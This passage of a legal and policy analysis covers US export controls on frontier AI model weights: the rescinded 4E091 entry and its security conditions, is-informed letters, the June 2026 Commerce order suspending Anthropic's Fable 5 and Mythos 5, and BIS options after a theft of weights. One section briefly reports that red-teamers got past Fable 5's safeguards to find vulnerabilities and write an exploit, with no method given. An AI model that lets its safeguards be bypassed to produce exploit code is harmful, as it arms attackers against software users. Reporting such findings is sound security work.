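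Some dangerous models fall below the 10^26 threshold because they need little computing. BIS's example of a threat was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help non-experts make weapons. Specialized models of that kind usually take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, but it set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS did not carry the lower threshold over into 4E091, so someone could have stolen a specialized biology model that the entry did not control.

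BIS excluded open-weight models from the control. It described this as its general practice, since published technology is mostly outside the EAR. It also cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, which found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor them instead.

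Open models also affected which closed models BIS controlled. A closed model was exempt if training it took fewer operations than would be needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would have been exempt, although it was well above the basic threshold. BIS's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), explained more simply that closed models less powerful than the best open ones were not controlled. The exemption made sense because a foreign buyer who could not get the closed model would download an open one instead. Under this exemption, the threshold rose whenever someone published a better model.

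A company could also train an open model further and keep the result private. Mondaq reports that BIS left such models uncontrolled if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the original training operations, whichever was higher. A company using an open model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations could therefore add up to 5 × 10^25. This exemption protected the many businesses that adapt open models. A developer unsure about its model could ask BIS to confirm that 4E091 did not apply.

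Under section 734.9(l), BIS's foreign direct product rule for model weights, altered copies of controlled models remained under the control entry. A thief who quantized a controlled model on American chips abroad would therefore not have removed it from control.

### Who could receive the weights

BIS required a license to export, reexport or transfer 4E091 weights to any country, even Canada or the United Kingdom. In practice, the rule's effect depended mostly on where the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered.

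The favored places were the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places where the government had taken steps to prevent diversion and where companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied interests. The list left out some close partners, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. BIS would review license applications for recipients based outside the listed places under a presumption of denial.

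A license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies based in the favored places hold the weights without applying for a license, as long as they kept the copy in a facility that met certain security conditions, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. An American developer could therefore have kept the one-terabyte file in its own data center in Dubai. An Emirati company would have needed a license to receive the same file, even on a server in London, and BIS would probably have refused to grant one.

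The regulations also exempted some releases to foreign staff. A company headquartered in one of the favored places did not need a license to give its permanent regular employees access to the weights, whatever their nationality. For example, an American developer could let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff in California work with the file. This spared AI companies a lot of paperwork, since many of their researchers come from abroad. It also weakened the control against insiders, because in many cases the first violation would have come only when the file left the country.

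BIS placed no new restrictions on using models over the internet. A customer in a country not on the list could still send questions to a model running in Virginia, because the weights did not move. The control therefore did not restrict distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

### The security conditions

The license exception is the part of the 2025 rule most directly relevant to theft. Its conditions appear in three paragraphs of a supplement to part 748 of the EAR, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulatory text, reproduces them. BIS wrote the supplement mainly for large data centers seeking advance approval to receive American chips, then applied the same paragraphs to weights stored abroad under the exception.

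Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud companies that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes.

The second paragraph required the company to store the weights on machines that no other organization used. The company also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, determine the data rate each one needed to function, and monitor and cap the flow at that rate. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the interface had to be narrow, such as a service that only answers users' requests, and the company had to secure it against extraction.

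For the one-terabyte file, six months implies a limit of about 63 kilobytes per second, or roughly 10,000 English words per second. A popular chatbot would exceed that in normal use and would need the narrower kind of interface. An engineer with an ordinary one-gigabit connection to the storage machines would far exceed it, so the condition would have forced companies to close or narrow such connections. The condition resembles the limits on outgoing data that RAND lists at its fourth security level, although BIS did not require companies to build the limits into hardware.

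The third paragraph required the company to screen everyone with access to the data center or its systems. The company could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, and it had to examine the current ties of anyone who had worked for a company from such a country. It also needed a program to detect insider threats.

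These requirements would have made a copy in Dubai harder to steal than many copies in America probably are. But they applied only to copies held abroad. The exception did not require developers to protect the original weights in Virginia or California, where a foreign intelligence service would be most likely to look for them. BIS was using its power over exports, and a file that stays in the country is not an export, so a developer that never sent its weights abroad could ignore the conditions.

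The three paragraphs also did not expressly require companies to tell BIS if somebody stole the weights. Elsewhere in the supplement, BIS required approved data centers to report theft or loss of chips in transit within 30 days. A similar duty for weights would have imposed little burden and alerted BIS to secret thefts, which it badly needs to know about.

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies 365 days to meet the security conditions, compared with 120 days for most of the rule. Even if BIS had enforced the rule on schedule, the conditions would not have been mandatory until 15 January 2026.

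### The warning to cloud companies

BIS also addressed companies that rent out computing power. It added an item to its list of red flags, the warning signs that oblige an exporter to ask questions before going ahead. The new red flag applied when a cloud company helped train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer based outside the favored places. BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would then export the weights without a license, and warned that the cloud company would then have aided and abetted a violation. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, it had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

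This would have made little difference to stolen weights, because a thief needs to run the model, not train it again, and BIS expressly did not restrict renting computing power to run models. A cloud company that found a stolen controlled copy on its machines would instead have faced the general ban on servicing illegally exported items.

### Non-enforcement and removal

The incoming Trump administration kept the rule under review until days before the compliance date. The Federal Register's record lists 67 public comments on the rule (BIS, 2025). On 12–13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS left its older controls on chips in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

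BIS argued that the rule burdened industry with unnecessary regulation, harmed relations with countries it had placed in a second tier, and "stifled American innovation", according to Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Swanson and other lawyers at the time described the announcement as a rescission, but legally it was only a promise to rescind the rule. BIS planned to complete the rescission with a notice in the Federal Register and to write a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes, but it did neither for 18 months.

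A rule about foreign companies' remote access to American chips also formally removed the control. BIS released the rule in mid-November 2026 and scheduled it for publication on 19 November, when it would take effect. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". BIS's announcement attributed the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule. Neither WilmerHale nor the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists a new control on weights among the rule's main provisions.

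Because of the 18-month delay, the license requirement was formally in force from 15 May 2025, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. The requirement had probably begun to matter by 2026, since models just short of 10^26 operations in January 2025 would have successors well above it a year later if computing kept growing as BIS described. A person who stole such a model in the summer of 2026, for example, and sent it abroad without a license broke the rule. The rule's removal would not necessarily protect the thief, because in *United States v. Hark* (1944) the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for violating a wartime price regulation that the government had since revoked.

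Prosecutors would still have a hard time with a case that rested on 4E091, because export crimes require willful conduct and a defense lawyer would point to BIS's public promise not to enforce the entry. That defense is stronger for an exporter who relied on the promise than for a hacker who was also breaking other laws. Prosecutors who could bring other charges would probably leave 4E091 out.

### Whether BIS should have dropped it

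The reasons BIS gave in May 2025 were mainly about chips and the ranking of countries. The complaint about second-tier status came from governments whose companies would have faced limits on chip purchases. BIS could have withdrawn those limits and kept 4E091, since the entry, its license requirement and its exception were separate provisions. BIS does not appear to have explained publicly why it also dropped the control on weights.

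Even so, there is a decent case for dropping the control. In May 2025 the entry may have covered few or no models, and few developers wanted to give foreign companies their most valuable files. They mostly sell access over the internet, which BIS never restricted. A developer that wanted a data center abroad would have had to pay for yearly assessments and staff checks on top of its own security. The presumption of denial would also have hurt a developer that wanted to install a model on the premises of an Indian bank or a Swiss drug company, for instance.

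The argument for keeping the control is that developers do not protect their weights well enough without it. They have strong commercial reasons to do so, yet the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that neither could stop advanced state hackers. Government requirements could have led companies to improve their security more than the market did, at least for copies abroad.

The timing was also bad, because BIS gave up the control just as models were likely to reach the threshold, and no replacement has followed. A dormant entry could have been useful, since the department could have started enforcing it as soon as a theft made that necessary, with definitions, a list of allies and a review policy already in place. After 19 November 2026, BIS has to write those from scratch or copy them from a repealed rule.

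BIS kept a narrower version of its warning to cloud companies. In a policy statement issued with the May 2025 announcement, it said that supplying computing power to train models for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries was a red flag that the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The new warning depends on what the model might be used for, not on whether its weights need a license.

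### How much it would have helped against a thief

BIS's control would have been most useful against diversion, because a diverted copy starts out in the hands of a known company. Fewer foreign companies would have had copies. Those that did would have had dedicated machines, rate limits and screened staff, and an outside assessor would have checked their records each year. If a German customer had then passed its copy to an arms maker in another country, the violation would have been obvious, and BIS could have named and punished the company.

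The control would have done much less against a foreign state that hacked a developer in the United States, where the security conditions did not apply. It would have mattered mainly after the theft. Because 4E091 weights needed a license for every destination, any unlicensed transfer abroad, even to Germany, would have been a violation. BIS's rules on stolen passwords and illegally exported items would also have applied.

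The entry would also have kept fine-tuned copies subject to U.S. export controls, because weights that need a license for every destination always count as American content under the *de minimis* rules.

A public leak would have been the worst case for 4E091, partly because it was unclear whether a thief's upload counted as publication, and partly because the leak could have ended the control on models that nobody had leaked. BIS tied the threshold to the best published model, and used the ordinary definition in section 734.7 to decide what was published. If three developers had closed models that took 2, 3 and 5 × 10^26 operations, all more advanced than any open model, BIS would have controlled all three. If somebody then stole and posted the largest, and the posting counted as publication, it would have become the new benchmark, and developers could have exported the other two without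 a license too. BIS seems not to have intended this. Its supplement on data centers expressly exempted the "intentional publication" of weights, which suggests that it had developers' own releases in mind. But the entry's test did not include the word "intentional", and a new control would need to add it before anything leaked.

BIS also could not have enforced the control against a foreign government in practice. A Chinese intelligence agency that ran the file on computers in China would have broken American law, but no one would have been within reach to arrest. The license requirement would have been useful against people and companies around such an agency that have something to lose in the United States or an allied country, such as a hosting company, a supplier or a contractor who travels.

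### How BIS classifies weights now

BIS has published no statement on how to classify weights now that 4E091 is gone. Under the rules it applies to classification requests, the weights of almost any commercial model are presumably EAR99, as they were before January 2025, because no entry describes them. A developer can ask BIS for an official classification.

Someone might argue that another entry on the control list covers a particularly dangerous model. ECCN 4E001 already covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which is software that gets past a computer's defenses, and a model that writes such software well could arguably contain that technology. The argument is weak for general-purpose models, because BIS generally limits entries of this kind to technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function, and the same weights also perform many unrelated tasks.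 It is stronger for a model fine-tuned mainly to attack computers.

The difference between the two classifications is large for most transfers:

| Transfer of the one-terabyte file | Under 4E091 | As EAR99 |
|---|---|---|
| An American developer stores it in its own data center in Dubai | No application if the site meets the security conditions | No license |
| The developer sends it to an Emirati company | License, with a presumption of denial | No license |
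| The developer sends it to a Chinese company | License, with a presumption of denial | No license |
| Anyone sends it to North Korea | License, with a presumption of denial | License |
| A Chinese engineer on the developer's permanent staff opens it in California | No license | No license |

The last column applies to ordinary recipients and purposes. Even for EAR99 weights, the exporter needs a license if it knows that the recipient will use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles, or that the recipient is a military intelligence service of China or certain other countries. It also needs a license in almost all cases if the recipient is on the Entity List, or if BIS has told it by letter that it needs one, as BIS told Anthropic in June 2026. These rules depend on who receives the file or why, so a thief who passes a stolen model to an unknown company in Dubai may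 not trigger any of them.

BIS could close that gap without repeating its January 2025 rulemaking. The EAR have a temporary class, the 0Y521 series, for items that are not on the control list but give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that BIS wants to control for foreign policy reasons. Items in the class need a license for every destination except Canada. The classification lasts one year, and BIS can extend it while the government asks its partners to adopt the same control. In January 2020, BIS used the series for AI software that automatically analyzes satellite and aerial images, which is a close precedent for model weights.

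A temporary entry for weights, under the number 0E521, would suit the first days after a theft. BIS could describe the stolen model, or all models of its kind, in a few lines and publish the rule without asking for comments first. The rule would apply only to transfers after its publication, so it would not cover the thief's first export.

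## Imposing a license requirement by letter, as in June 2026

The fastest way for BIS to create a license requirement is to write to one company. Several sections of part 744 of the EAR, the part on dangerous uses and recipients, let BIS inform a person that it now needs a license for particular exports. Exporters call the notice an is-informed letter. The requirement starts when the company receives it, and BIS can even give the notice by phone if it follows up in writing within two working days. BIS does not have to publish the letter or ask for comments first, and the item needs no entry on the control list. That last point matters for weights, which have had no entry since BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026. (When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June, the entry was still in the regulations, but BIS had promised not to enforce it.)

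Each section lets BIS use this power only when it sees an unacceptable risk of a particular kind, for example that the item will contribute to a foreign nuclear program or a biological weapon, or help the military intelligence service of a listed country. BIS can then act on any item subject to the EAR, including an EAR99 item that exporters could otherwise ship almost anywhere.

Before 2026, BIS used these letters mostly in the chip trade. In August 2022 it wrote to Nvidia and AMD about their best AI chips, and in October it published a general rule for such chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that private letters often come before public restrictions. Sometimes no rule follows, as when BIS told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier rules.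 Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and the only public record of the requirement was Nvidia's own investor filing, according to the National Law Review. BIS reversed its position in July 2025, again without a public document. A company in Nvidia's position has good reason to obey at once rather than sue the office that will decide its next license application.

### Interim controls and temporary codes

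Congress endorsed letters of this kind when it passed ECRA. Section 4817 directs the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and the Commerce Secretary to control them. The Secretary may begin with interim controls, and the statute's example is informing a person that an export needs a license. Congress set no deadline for replacing interim controls with a permanent rule.

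Section 4817 controls apply only to technologies already identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology, including AI, but a request for comments on a category does not identify any technology in it. A theft would leave no time for the identification process. If BIS wants to rely on section 4817 in an emergency, it should identify the weights of the most capable closed models beforehand. It would then have to require a license at least for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. This would be a small burden on developers, since few of them want to send closed weights to China.

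The temporary 0Y521 codes avoid this problem, because BIS can assign one with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments and ask for comments afterwards. It did so on 6 January 2020 for geospatial-imagery software, which it classified as 0D521 (the D stands for software). The rule took effect on publication, and the public had 60 days to comment. BIS later renewed the entry.

The 2020 entry was narrower than many AI companies had feared. It covered software specially designed to train a neural network to find objects in images taken from above, and only if the software let a user mark examples of an object on screen, adjusted those examples for differences in scale, color and rotation, trained the network on them, and then used the network to find matching objects. This kept ordinary image software outside the entry, but it also showed competitors that they could avoid the entry by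 leaving out any one of the four features. A thief can't redesign a stolen model in the same way, so an entry for stolen weights would not have this weakness if it covered fine-tuned and quantized copies.

BIS therefore has a private instrument and a public one, and they differ in ways that matter after a theft:

| | Is-informed letter | Temporary 0Y521 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license | Only those BIS has informed | Everyone |
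| Destinations | Those BIS names | All except Canada |
| Visible to the public | No, unless someone discloses it | Yes |
| How long it lasts | Until BIS withdraws it | One year, with possible extensions |

### The Anthropic letters

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in a program called Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic gives this account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

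Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report in Business Standard quotes the central sentence. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a license before any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply, but not why the restrictions were necessary.

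HSF Kramer, a law firm, writes on Mondaq that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic did not mention this deadline in its statements and said the order took effect immediately, as is-informed letters normally do, so the 90 minutes may have been an informal allowance. The difference had little practical effect because Anthropic disabled both models that evening.

Anthropic disabled the covered models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the deemed-export part of the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Anthropic would have had to distinguish a French student in Ohio from an American classmate. It also had to cut off its own foreign employees. The company's other models stayed online.

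The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks compared the result to making a cyber weapon work. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called it a narrow bypass that had revealed minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but if the results are right, the order did very little to reduce the hacking ability available worldwide.

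Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on the following Monday, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown. (An analysis of both letters on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown puts them one week apart, but they were two weeks apart.) The second letter lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes passages in which Lutnick wrote that he had evaluated "diversion risks" and reserved the right to change the list of approved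 organizations "at any time".

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick linked the release to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity.

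Some control over Mythos 5 continued after the license requirement ended. Anthropic wrote afterward that it was still coordinating with the government on which further partners, at home and abroad, could use the model. In July the National Law Review described the model as still limited to approved US institutions. On 3 August, five senators asked what authority the administration relied on when it got a developer to change a model, formally or informally, under the threat of export controls. Their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), also asked how a company could present technical evidence or appeal.

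The senators warned that foreign customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available may turn to Chinese ones. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the Chinese company Z.ai's release of an open-weight model the day after the order as a reaction to it. Z.ai can hardly have trained a model overnight, so the order can at most have affected the timing and the advertising. The paper makes a stronger general point, that a government that switches off a service overnight gives foreign buyers a reason to want models they can run themselves.

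### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Almost everyone who lost access to Fable 5 had used it through Anthropic's servers and had never received its weights. Lutnick's order covered these users only if letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it or releasing it to that person.

BIS had long taken the opposite view of similar services. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that are still on BIS's website and that cloud companies rely on. The first covered renting out computing power, and the last covered software that customers use online. BIS consistently held that remote use is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. BIS can change its position, but it has not withdrawn the opinions, and a company facing penalties could fairly argue that it had followed them.

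Commerce could argue that heavy use of a model lets a foreign company distill it, so that access amounts to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that an engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model one. This comparison works for the French student in Ohio but is weaker for users abroad, since sending object code out of the country is an export. For a user in Paris, the simpler answer is that only the model's replies cross the border.

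Those replies are the government's best argument, since some of them may count as technology if they help someone develop a controlled item. But that would justify a license requirement only for replies of that kind, not for a recipe or a translation. Lutnick restricted the models themselves without identifying any controlled item that they help to develop. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", although Mayer Brown notes that this wording dates back to at least 1996.

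The order had a firm legal basis for Anthropic employees who handle the weights, because they receive the file itself. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export law, but he also points out that excluding these employees could keep out the researchers a company needs to fix a dangerous model. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted these employees for Mythos 5.

According to Tech Policy Press, the trouble arose because Commerce applied export rules developed for separate transfers of an identifiable item to a service that people anywhere can use at any time. Congress has been working on this through the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control under ECRA. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. BillTrack50 summarizes the bill's definition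 of remote access as a foreign person's access to a US-controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is, if the access poses a serious risk to national security.

The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. A companion bill by Senator David McCormick has been in the same committee since December 2025 (WTFVote, *Remote Access Security Act*). Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown read the House vote as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because courts give little weight to what one chamber of a later Congress thought an earlier law meant, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt.

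### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick cited two authorities, section 744.22(b) of the EAR and section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA. Neither fits the order well.

Under section 744.22(b), BIS can require a license for specific exports if it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that risk a factual basis in the public record. A ban covering only China would have been easy to evade, because a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in a friendly country. But the rule works best when BIS can identify the exports that concern it, and every use by every foreigner in the world is hard to describe as "specific exports". Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions to impose a worldwide requirement on every foreign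 person.

The problem with section 4817 is that the process it requires is missing. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had completed the required interagency and public notice steps before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip them. Their letter, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), requested an answer by 26 June. In August the senators were still asking about the legal basis.

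Section 4817 also contains a possibly more important exemption for "informational materials" such as books and films. Congress took it from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most sanctions, which bars the president from restricting trade in these materials. The *Harvard Law Review* essay describes the exemption as a limit that the EAR lack, which is true in general but not for controls under section 4817. If a model or its answers count as informational materials, the Secretary can't use section 4817 to control them. Section 744.22 has no such exemption, so the order might have survived on that ground.

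### Why no court decided the question

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, and asked the court to set the order aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the emergency powers act. It also argued that the models or their outputs were informational materials.

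The case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, ended without a ruling. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that the company had voluntarily dropped its claims. The order had already been lifted, so the judge had little left to decide.

Legion would have had a hard time anyway, because ECRA keeps most such disputes out of court. Under section 4821, a challenger can't make the usual arguments that an agency ignored the evidence, explained itself badly or should have asked for public comments. A challenger can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the department acted entirely outside its authority.

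In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, whose decisions would have bound Legion's judge, explained how narrow the second claim is. A Chinese textile maker argued that ECRA did not let Commerce restrict it over alleged human rights abuses. The court refused to suspend the restriction, holding that a challenger must show that the department plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is clear and mandatory. A serious argument about the meaning of "release" does not meet that test. Legion's arguments about the skipped process and the exemption for informational materials were better because both rest on express limits in the statute, but they affect only one of Lutnick's two grounds.

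Anthropic was the obvious party to bring a case, but it chose to negotiate, although it was already suing the administration over a separate decision to blacklist it as a supplier. Negotiating made commercial sense because officials had told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their concerns, Fortune (2026) reported, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than 18 days. The government may therefore be able to keep imposing license requirements by letter for some time on legal theories that no judge has tested.

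### What a letter could do after a theft

The authority fit the June case badly but would fit a theft quite well. If a Chinese intelligence service copied the one-terabyte file from a server in Virginia, BIS's rules would cover the file, the transfer would plainly be an export, and the recipient would be the kind that section 744.22 describes. BIS would not have to claim that typing a question is an export. Section 744.22 fits less well if the thief is a criminal group with no known ties to a state. For a model that can help design a pathogen, BIS could use the parallel provision on chemical and biological weapons in section 744.4.

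The first letter would go to the developer. It could require a license before the company sends the weights anywhere else, and before any foreign data center or customer that already has a copy passes it on. After a theft or leak, the developer may not need to be told this, but its customers might. BIS could write to them directly, because the rule covers anyone it informs, including companies abroad. Whether a foreign company obeys depends largely on how much it needs American suppliers and banks.

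BIS should restrict only the weights in such a letter, not use of the model on the developer's own servers. The June 2026 letter also covered remote users, which forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everybody, and restricting them would do nothing about a stolen copy. From the first day, BIS should also exempt the developer's foreign staff, or at least those it has vetted, because some of them will know the systems that the thief got through.

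If somebody posts the weights publicly, BIS could write to the sites that host them. A site such as GitHub cannot check the nationality of everyone who downloads a file any better than Anthropic could, so a license requirement for foreign recipients would in practice lead it to remove the file for everyone. That goes further than the letter would require, but it would help BIS. The legal basis is weaker here, because an is-informed letter works only on items subject to the EAR and a leaked file may count as published. Most large American sites would probably comply before disputing the letter, as Anthropic did, but BIS could not use this approach for copies shared over BitTorrent, because there is no company to write to.

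A letter binds only the people BIS has informed, and BIS may not know where to send one to the thief. His next transfer of EAR99 weights, say from Frankfurt to Dubai, may therefore still need no license, and a company that receives the file from him may break no export rule either.

BIS can close that gap only with a public measure, either a 0Y521 entry or a notice under section 744.22, which BIS may also issue as an amendment to the regulations. But investigators who are still tracing a secret theft may not want the thief to learn that they know about it, and if the measure named the model, other governments would learn which weights to look for. In that case, BIS could start with letters to a few companies and keep a drafted rule ready to publish once the investigators finish or the file appears online.

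Letters could also improve security before a theft or after a first one. No export rule requires developers to protect weights inside the United States. But an American developer with foreign customers and staff could lose a lot from a license requirement, and in June Commerce lifted one in exchange for commitments on safeguards and reporting. It could use the same approach to get limits on outgoing data, fewer people with access to the weights, and prompt reports of intrusions. This is a crude way to make security policy because the terms stay private and may differ between competitors. It also depends on developers believing the threat, and after June they have reason to doubt that the government would keep a leading model switched off for long.

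### Letters to cloud and chip companies

Once a frontier model is in the wrong hands, letters to cloud companies are more useful, because the holder needs large computers to run the model and may have to rent them. Under BIS's opinions, renting out computing power is a service and not an export. BIS can instead use section 744.6, which lets it inform a US person that a license is required for specific activities that could support certain weapons programs or foreign military intelligence services. Support can include performing a service.

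BIS used this power broadly in October 2022, when it informed Americans, by published rule, that they needed a license to help certain advanced Chinese chip factories. Some American engineers stopped working at those factories within days. BIS could use the same power to inform a cloud company by letter that it needs a license to run the stolen model for specified customers. This would work even if the leaked file counts as published, because the restriction applies to the service, not the file. But the power requires a link to one of the listed dangers, so it would not cover a customer who only wants to use an expensive chatbot for free.

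A letter could also put a cloud company on notice, since the ban on servicing illegally exported items applies only to those who know of the violation. An honest company may not know what its customers are running. If BIS described the stolen file and gave its digital fingerprint, the company would have trouble claiming ignorance. Because quantization changes the fingerprint, the description should also include details that quantization doesn't change, such as the number and arrangement of the model's layers. BIS can't use an is-informed letter to order the company to search its customers' machines, and many cloud companies have promised customers not to look.

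BIS could send a chip company a letter requiring a license for sales to customers whom the government suspects of running the stolen model. Nvidia's experience with the H20 shows that a letter can stop a product line within a day. A letter would not affect chips the holder of the weights already owns, and it would have little effect on chips the holder buys through resellers that BIS has not informed. BIS would have to send each additional supplier its own letter, and secrecy would be lost as the number of letters grew. Once BIS knows which company holds the weights, it can bind every supplier at once by publishing the company's name.

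## Putting those who hold the weights on the Entity List

The Entity List is BIS's public list of foreign parties that may not receive items subject to the EAR without a license. It includes companies, universities, government bodies and individuals. A single listing binds every supplier and also covers EAR99 items.

### How BIS puts a name on the list

To list a party, BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS does not have to prove that anyone broke a law. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* includes examples such as supporting terrorism, obstructing American checks on exported goods, and conduct that creates a risk of violating the EAR. The examples do not include stealing a model, but they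 are only illustrations. A company that fronts for a foreign intelligence service and holds a stolen frontier model would easily meet the general test.

Investigators may find out where the weights are stored before they know who controls them. In limited circumstances, BIS can list an address without a name, and the license requirement then applies to everyone who uses that address. BIS can also list a party that poses a risk because of circumstances outside the party's control, which might include a data center that unknowingly hosts the weights. It can't list Americans, so it couldn't list an employee in California who sold the weights or the American cloud company that stores them.

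The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a name. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two more senior bodies and finally to the President. The committee can vote on the day it receives a proposal, so the procedure itself need not take long in an emergency.

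Removing a company from the list takes a unanimous committee vote, so any one department can block it. The company can ask the committee to remove it but can't appeal a refusal within the Commerce Department. This could be a problem when a foreign data center hosted stolen weights unknowingly and is willing to help investigators, because BIS can threaten to list it but can't promise on its own to remove it later.

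BIS publishes each listing in the Federal Register as a final rule, without asking for comments first, and does not have to disclose much. In the January 2025 notice that listed the Chinese AI company Zhipu, BIS gave one sentence of reasons for ten companies (Federal Register, 2025). Such limited disclosure would suit a case of stolen weights, where most of the evidence would probably come from intelligence agencies.

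BIS usually includes a grace period so that goods in transit are not stranded. The Zhipu rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025, allowed shipments already on board a carrier that day to arrive under the old rules until 18 February. After a theft, such a grace period would let a last shipment of chips reach the holder of the weights. BIS writes the clause separately for each rule, so it could leave it out.

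### Foreign-made chips and Footnote 4

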